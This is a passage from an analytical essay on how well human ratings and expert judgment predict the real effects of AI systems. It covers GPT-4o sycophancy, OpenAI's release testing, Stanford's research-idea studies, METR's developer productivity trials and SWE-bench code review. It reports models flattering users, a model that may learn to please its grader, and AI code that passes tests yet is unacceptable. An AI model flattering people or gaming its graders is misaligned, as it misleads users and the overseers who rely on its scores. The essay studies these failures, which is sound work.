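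Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid. They applied an AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to three sets of human preferences, including the Anthropic data. The figures below are the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

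| Data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement. However, the Arena figures fit the GPT-4o case quite well. Arena visitors typically ask their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, and they favoured agreement most when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the Community Alignment annotators, whom researchers had recruited in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Developers who train on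 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings get feedback from people who are asking their own questions, as Arena visitors do.

Besides ratings, information about the user can also contribute to sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

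### Advice that flatters

Advice that agrees with the user about a personal conflict is a good test of approval, because researchers can ask people both how much they liked the advice and what they now intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked both questions in three experiments with 2,405 American participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They released a preprint in October 2025, and *Science* published the final version in March 2026.

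In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly. The voters had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a supportive or a critical model. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated effect, in points, of supportive advice compared with critical advice.

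| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the advice | "I was right" | Willingness to repair | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

People rated the supportive advice 9% to 15% higher and were about 13% more inclined to seek more of it. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive advice. The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, with no detectable effect on willingness to repair the relationship. Making a sycophantic model sound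 less warm would therefore probably not solve the problem.

In the imagined conflicts, it is reasonable to count less willingness to apologise as a worse result, because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong. The real conflicts are less clear, because nobody knew who had been at fault and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether anyone made peace.

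Another problem is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism rather than with a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. So the difference could arise because criticism makes people more willing to apologise, even if flattery has little effect.

A later set of experiments did include a neutral model. In the longest, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

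At the end, users of the sycophantic version rated satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people and showed no detectable change in intellectual humility. In a separate single-conversation study of 1,099 people, sycophantic advice did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than neutral advice did. This makes it more likely that criticism explains part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although blame and willingness to repair are different measures.

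The harm in these three weeks looks modest, but it did not show up in the ratings. In session after session, people found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

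Waiting three weeks would not have turned these users against a flattering model, which matters because one of OpenAI's first remedies was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people through 28 days of daily conversations with ChatGPT, but it varied the topic, not the model's sycophancy, so it can't show whether waiting another week would help.

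### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It said testers' impressions could justify blocking a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

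OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports the first results. In training, OpenAI had scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On fixed test conversations, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements, but if OpenAI graded the tests in the same way as the training, they have the same weakness as the A/B test of HH, because a model that has learned to please the grader could improve its score by more than its behaviour.

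In April, OpenAI had no release test that would have shown a rise in sycophancy. It later began testing for related problems too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance.

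The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester's objection to a popular version will still conflict with the company's goal of increasing daily use.

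### The missing record of warnings

With hindsight, OpenAI should have held back HH because of some testers' unease, and the company says so. But we know about their unease because the release went badly. If testers feel uneasy about most new versions, their unease about HH was only weak evidence of a problem.

OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If testers had objected to one of the five at random, they would have had a 20% chance of picking the April 2025 update. Their opinion of the previous version, called GG, would be more informative. OpenAI restored that version, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say whether the testers approved GG, and so missed the same fault a month earlier, or objected to it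 and were right twice.

To find out how well testers' warnings predict serious faults, a company would need a record of every candidate version. Before seeing the A/B results, testers would write down their opinion, including what bothered them and how sure they were. They would need to do this even when nothing bothered them, or the record would be as lopsided as the Reds' scouting reports. Later, people who hadn't seen these entries would decide which versions had serious faults.

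Suppose that 5 of 40 releases turned out to be seriously faulty and that testers had warned about 4 of the 5. That sounds impressive, but it leaves out the false alarms:

| Warnings before the 35 harmless releases | Chance of a fault after a warning | Chance of a fault without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6, or 67% | 1 of 34, or 3% |
| 14 | 4 of 18, or 22% | 1 of 22, or 5% |

Even the second group of testers would be worth listening to. If a delay always prevents the fault, delaying after a warning from this group is worthwhile when a bad release does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a delay. For the first group, the threshold is 1.5 times. The product had 500 million weekly users, so a delay of a few days to investigate would probably have been worthwhile after a warning from either group. Cancelling the update would have needed stronger evidence.

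At five major updates a year, OpenAI would need eight years to collect 40 releases, and by then the testers and the models would have changed. Under its new policy, a version that testers block never reaches the public, so nobody learns whether the testers were right.

A quicker method would be to run the current sycophancy tests on old versions, including candidates OpenAI never released, and compare the results with what testers wrote at the time. If the notes and the old models still exist, this could take only weeks. But it would cover only faults the company has since learned to measure, so it would count a tester's correct warning about any other problem as a false alarm.

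## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

Researchers at Stanford University asked experts to score research ideas that nobody had tried, paid other researchers to carry out some of them, and had reviewers score the finished projects. This produced a record of opinions from before the results were known, and OpenAI has published no such record for its testers. The Stanford researchers assigned the ideas at random, so low-scoring ideas were as likely to be tried as high-scoring ones. Range restriction is therefore much less of a problem than in baseball.

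### Scoring the proposals

In the first round, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, wrote one proposal each. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting a language model, which take few resources to test. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by repeatedly asking the model which of two proposals was better. A language model then put every proposal into the same style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing the source.

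The system's top-ranked ideas scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas, averaging 5.64 against 4.84. The experts' overall scores correlated 0.85 with their scores for excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. They seem to have given novelty a lot of weight and feasibility very little.

The contest favoured the AI in some ways. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is fairly ordinary by their standards. The AI's entries were the ones it ranked highest out of thousands. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, also notes this extensive sampling. The AI's proposals were 32% longer, and people comparing chatbot answers tend to prefer the longer one.

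### Carrying them out

For the second round, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without being told whether it came from an AI or a person. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average, then handed in their code and a short paper. 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote four or five reviews of each project, 181 in total.

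| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | p, difference in change | p, difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

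Reviewers predicted how effective each idea would be in the "before" score and judged its measured results in the "after" score. On the later review form, a 3 means that a method mostly did no better than existing ones, and a 5 means mixed results. The average AI idea scored about 4.

After the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but those differences aren't significant when each idea counts once. They are significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. Si and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they concede that they can't confirm it. So experts overrated the AI ideas relative to the human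 ones, but we don't know that the human ideas were better.

### Picking the better ideas

For a funder choosing which proposals to support, whoever wrote them, the correlations between early and late scores matter more than the averages.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

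The experts predicted an average effectiveness score of 4.83 for the human ideas, close to the later average of 4.78, but their predictions for individual human ideas had a correlation of only 0.02 with the later scores. On these figures, a funder who backed the highest-scoring proposals would have done little better than one who chose at random.

However, the samples are small. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant, and with 19 ideas, about 0.46. So even the correlation of −0.32 for excitement is not good evidence that less exciting AI ideas turn out better.

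The early scores were also very noisy, since most ideas had only two or three reviewers. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed 98 of the ideas, splitting each idea's reviewers into two groups. The two groups' scores had a correlation of only 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. After adjusting for the smaller number of reviewers in each group, the reliability of the novelty score from all reviewers combined is about 0.42, with a wide margin of error.

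Noise this large can hide a real relationship. The correlation between two noisy scores is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The earlier scores had a reliability of 0.42. If the later scores had a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to 0.50 × √(0.42 × 0.60), or 0.25, which could easily go undetected in a study of 24 ideas. More reviewers per proposal would reduce the noise, but not the experts' shared tendency to overrate the AI ideas.

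### Changed ideas and poor execution

Si and colleagues allowed participants to change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method, and checked every change. Participants made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, such as switching to a newer model or a more suitable dataset. The limits on changes and the similar averages make it less likely that the AI ideas were good but were spoiled by the people who carried them out.

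To save time and money, participants replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six projects, all based on AI ideas. The original plans often called for experts or native speakers. One reviewer had praised one of these plans for human evaluation as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised the same project for lacking it. But excluding all six ideas makes the average fall in effectiveness slightly larger, 1.92 points instead of 1.88.

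Reviewers also scored how faithfully each project followed the original proposal. The AI projects averaged 6.42 and the human ones 6.48, and the two groups tied on code quality. Poor execution is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it. Participants worked an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, and reviewers rated the AI projects as less technically sound (4.73 versus 5.38). The AI's experimental plans may have been worse, or participants may have put in less effort once an idea looked unpromising.

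### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Many early reviewers assumed that the method would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", one wrote about an AI idea. Once the ideas had been carried out, nearly all reviewers discussed the actual results. They found, for instance, that an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

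They also criticised flaws that an expert could have noticed in the proposal, such as unusual measures of success, comparisons with only the weakest alternatives, and heavy computing requirements. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which the participant discovered when trying to use it. The early form had scores for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, but no separate score for the soundness of the experiments. Adding one, like the plate discipline grade that Keith Law wanted from scouts, might have helped.

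### Regression to the mean

Si and colleagues didn't choose ideas by score, so regression to the mean doesn't create a built-in bias in their comparison. If they had chosen ideas for their high scores, those ideas would tend to score lower the second time even if nothing about them had changed, because high scores are partly luck. The study's significance tests allow for the luck of a random draw.

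But the draw seems to have exaggerated the gap. The AI ideas that participants carried out averaged 6.00 for predicted effectiveness, while all 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.48, and a second set that one of the researchers picked by hand from its output averaged 5.57. The human ideas they carried out averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 for all 49. Measured from these full-set averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3, which reduces the gap between the falls from 1.83 points to between 1.04 and 1.13. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because it treats the whole departure from the full-set averages as luck, and more than half of the gap still remains.

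The AI's selection of ideas may have contributed in another way. Si and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank the ideas because it was the best model they tried at predicting which papers a conference had accepted. If it ranked ideas higher for the same superficial features that sway human reviewers, it would have picked ideas that they would overrate. A new panel of reviewers would then overrate them too, because the cause would be a shared bias rather than luck. The effect was probably modest, since the model's rankings agreed with the study's own reviewers only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

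### Apparent novelty

The AI ideas lost a point for novelty, which is odd because whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they had a full paper to read. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else. Changes in novelty scores correlated 0.43 with changes in effectiveness scores, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

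Some of the AI ideas that reviewers rated as novel probably weren't. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) asked experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts concluded that several examples showcased in earlier studies, including work from the first Stanford study, were plagiarised. People who presume plagiarism probably report more of it than neutral readers do. But the original reviewers spent only about half an hour on each review, which left little time to search for a disguised source.

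An idea can also seem fresh because the reviewer hasn't seen others like it. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine AI models the earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate existing work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The AI ideas in the Stanford study included Adaptive Contextual Pruning, Adaptive Semantic Masking and Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting. A reviewer who scored about four proposals could easily have missed the pattern, much as a ChatGPT user who rates one reply can miss a model's tendency to flatter.

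Searching the literature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, asked an AI judge to compare ideas that researchers had carried out with untested AI rewrites of earlier versions. The judge rated the researchers' ideas as more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrites in 3. When it could search for related work, the counts were 13 and 9. The judge found similar work for the researchers' specific claims but often found none for the vaguer claims in the rewrites, so it mistook vagueness for novelty.

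These results don't show how well early novelty scores predict success. Si and colleagues report the correlation between early and later novelty scores, but not the correlation between early novelty and later effectiveness, which would be novelty's cue validity. *HindSight* (2026) comes closer. It reports a correlation of −0.29 between an AI judge's novelty scores and how well AI ideas matched research that people later published. However, an idea that nobody else thinks of can't match anyone's later work, so this measure penalises originality.

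Feasibility looks like the more neglected cue. In *HindSight*, it correlated +0.25 with the same outcome. *HARPA* (2025) describes a system that generates research ideas. Experts rated its proposals as more feasible than a rival system's, and its proposals also succeeded more often when another AI system ran the experiments. This compares two systems rather than individual ideas, but it suggests that the Stanford reviewers were wrong to give feasibility so little weight.

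### Benchmark results instead of reviews

The Stanford study's final scores are still opinions. Even after reviewers saw the results, their overall scores correlated more strongly with their scores for excitement (0.77) than with those for effectiveness (0.65). If exciting ideas impress reviewers too easily, comparing their early and later scores will understate the error.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking which of two published methods had won on more benchmarks. Twenty-five NLP experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about what chance would give.

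Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The experts had only a weak shared opinion, and it didn't help them. Mathematical complexity often misled them into choosing the more complicated method when the simpler one worked better.

The descriptions did contain useful information. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. They also tried it on 33 comparisons from the Stanford projects, each between a new idea and an existing method. It got 21 right, which is less convincing because random guessing would get at least that many right about 8% of the time.

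Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on results from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. The small model had the advantage of thousands of past comparisons with known results, which experts rarely get.

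### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, so the Stanford results are evidence about how well experts judge untested ideas, not about what AI can do now. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models design experiments and interpret results, Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human researchers. The test supplied the research problems, so it didn't measure whether the model could choose good ones.

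When experiments take few resources, nobody needs to judge the ideas before testing them. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had AI models propose ideas, test them automatically and use the results to propose better ones. In training a small model to solve mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course. It also cut the time needed to train a language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

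Someone still has to choose which expensive experiments to run, and AI models may not be much better at this than people. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, a separate system attempted all of them, and AI auditors then rated their value. A model's first choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment the auditors valued most, but it wasn't clearly better than whichever experiment the model had written down first.

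Human experts no longer seem as impressed by AI proposals. In the blind reviews for *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals scored lower than human work from 2026, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. The human ideas came from finished papers, so they had passed a selection that the ideas in the first Stanford study had not. The reviewers may have become better at spotting weak proposals, or they may just have been comparing them with stronger human ideas.

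## Programmers' sense of how much AI code helps

Programmers can test AI-written code within minutes by running it, while people who review research proposals wait months for results. But programmers can rarely tell how much time the AI tool saved, because they almost never do the same task again without it to compare.

### The trial of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, estimated the missing figure with a randomised trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new work.

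The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table scales the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

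| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

Those models are long out of date, so the trial is no guide to how much AI helps programmers now. It is still useful for comparing what people believed with what happened. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the interval, the developers were wrong by 22 percentage points.

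The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They also recorded their own time on each task, and Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from those records. Yet the developers believed that AI had sped them up. Each had only about 15 tasks, of very different sizes, so they could hardly have spotted the slowdown by looking back.

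Screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work will seem faster, though there is little evidence for this explanation.

### Developers who won't work without AI

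METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR nonetheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data weak evidence of how much.

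Developers increasingly refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led to more refusals.

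Randomisation makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 3 minutes each on 70 of them and 40 minutes each on the other 30, which is 23.5% of the total time. If the developer withholds those 30 tasks from a trial, the measured saving will be 5%, even if the trial is run perfectly. This kind of selection lowers the average effect, whereas range restriction mainly weakens correlations.

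Developers' refusals to work without AI don't prove that the hidden gains are large, because developers base them on beliefs like the ones that were wrong in early 2025. They may also find working without AI unpleasant. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be much quicker with AI. This suggests developers have some idea which tasks AI will speed up, so the tasks they withheld probably had above-average gains. These estimates don't support savings as large as 18 hours out of 20.

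### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

The two can differ because people do different things once they have AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needed. Epoch AI, a research group, treats its own estimates of time saved as upper bounds for a similar reason, because without AI, engineers "would build less, or build differently".

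METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, or AI may help less with their work.

About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts could be over-represented. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey of model use, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

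### Accepted suggestions and finished tasks

Companies that sell coding tools can easily count how often programmers accept a suggestion. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this count tracks how well people work. Its 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as possible. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of several models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

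The table shows results for the three model families that Mozannar and colleagues tested in both forms. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

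People preferred CodeLlama-7b to the larger CodeLlama-34b, although the larger model sped them up more. In the chat version, people using the larger model finished a task about 23% faster than those using the smaller one (interval 3% to 39%). Participants complained that the larger model's code suggestions ignored the context and that its chat replies were slow, taking about 10 seconds instead of 5. Scale AI's users, by contrast, had tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load.

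Three models are too few to show that preference and performance are unrelated. GPT-3.5 ranked first on every measure, and the gap between the two CodeLlama models in accepted suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.19). But the study shows that a developer who chose between those two models by acceptance rate could easily have picked the worse one.

Whether AI appears to help programmers also depends on which outcome is measured. GPT-3.5 significantly reduced the time per completed task (p = 0.04), but no model detectably increased the number of tasks people finished. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that 35 minutes was too short for the time savings to add up to an extra task.

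The researchers also found that whether programmers kept accepted code was a better signal than acceptance alone. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so the researchers checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the ranking by programmers' speed. An editor can record this as easily as it records acceptance, with a wait of only a minute.

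### Pull requests and reverts

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

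AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output with the same developer's output before adopting AI, and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Other methods gave estimates of the average effect of adoption from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest were not statistically significant.

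The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant. That fits the 2025 trial, whose developers worked on mature projects. A programmer who correctly judges how much AI helps on one project may therefore misjudge it on another.

Developers could have met the company's pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they apparently didn't, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. However, AI can write longer code that does no more than shorter code, so larger pull requests don't show that each one achieved more. Counting pull requests also leaves out the cost of the tools. Spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

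The faster work may have been worse. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly over the period. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and removes the change instead of repairing it, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

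Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. The stable revert rate is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but it could miss code that works today and will be hard to change next year.

### From code to releases

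A software company cares more about shipping something people use than about pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect at several stages of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This avoided METR's problem of finding people willing to work without AI, and reduced the risk of unrecorded AI use in the comparison group.

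The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, an interactive agent writes code alongside the developer, and an autonomous agent works alone on a task. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
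| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | – | 30.5 |

AI multiplied output by 17 or raised it by less than a third, depending on the row. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. If a release takes 100 hours, including 40 of writing code, and AI makes the writing three times as fast, the release then takes about 73 hours and the team can ship 36% more. A programmer on that team who correctly says that AI has tripled the speed of writing code would still be wrong to expect three times as many releases.

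The sums are less reliable than the separate columns. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group went through all three increases. The row for releases covers only developers who had already released something in the weeks before adoption, which for Claude Code was 2,800 people out of more than 17,000. A minor update also counts the same as a major new version, so the number of releases would not reflect an improvement in what each one contains.

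Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose, and the number of new Android apps stopped falling and partly recovered. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, did not rise.

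This could mean that the additional apps aren't much good or that people take longer than three months to find them, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Download counts also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, as the company in the pull request study did. So flat downloads are a good reason to doubt that AI has produced many popular new apps, but they are weak evidence of whether it has helped most professional programmers.

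### Faults that automated tests miss

Companies often use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, to report how well their models write code. A solution passes if it satisfies automated tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for problems from three of the projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

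The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. An unadjusted comparison would therefore understate the AI's performance, because some rejections reflect the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

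Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the maintainers found real faults that the tests had missed. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR got similar results when it counted any solution more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the maintainers weren't just being fussy about small details.

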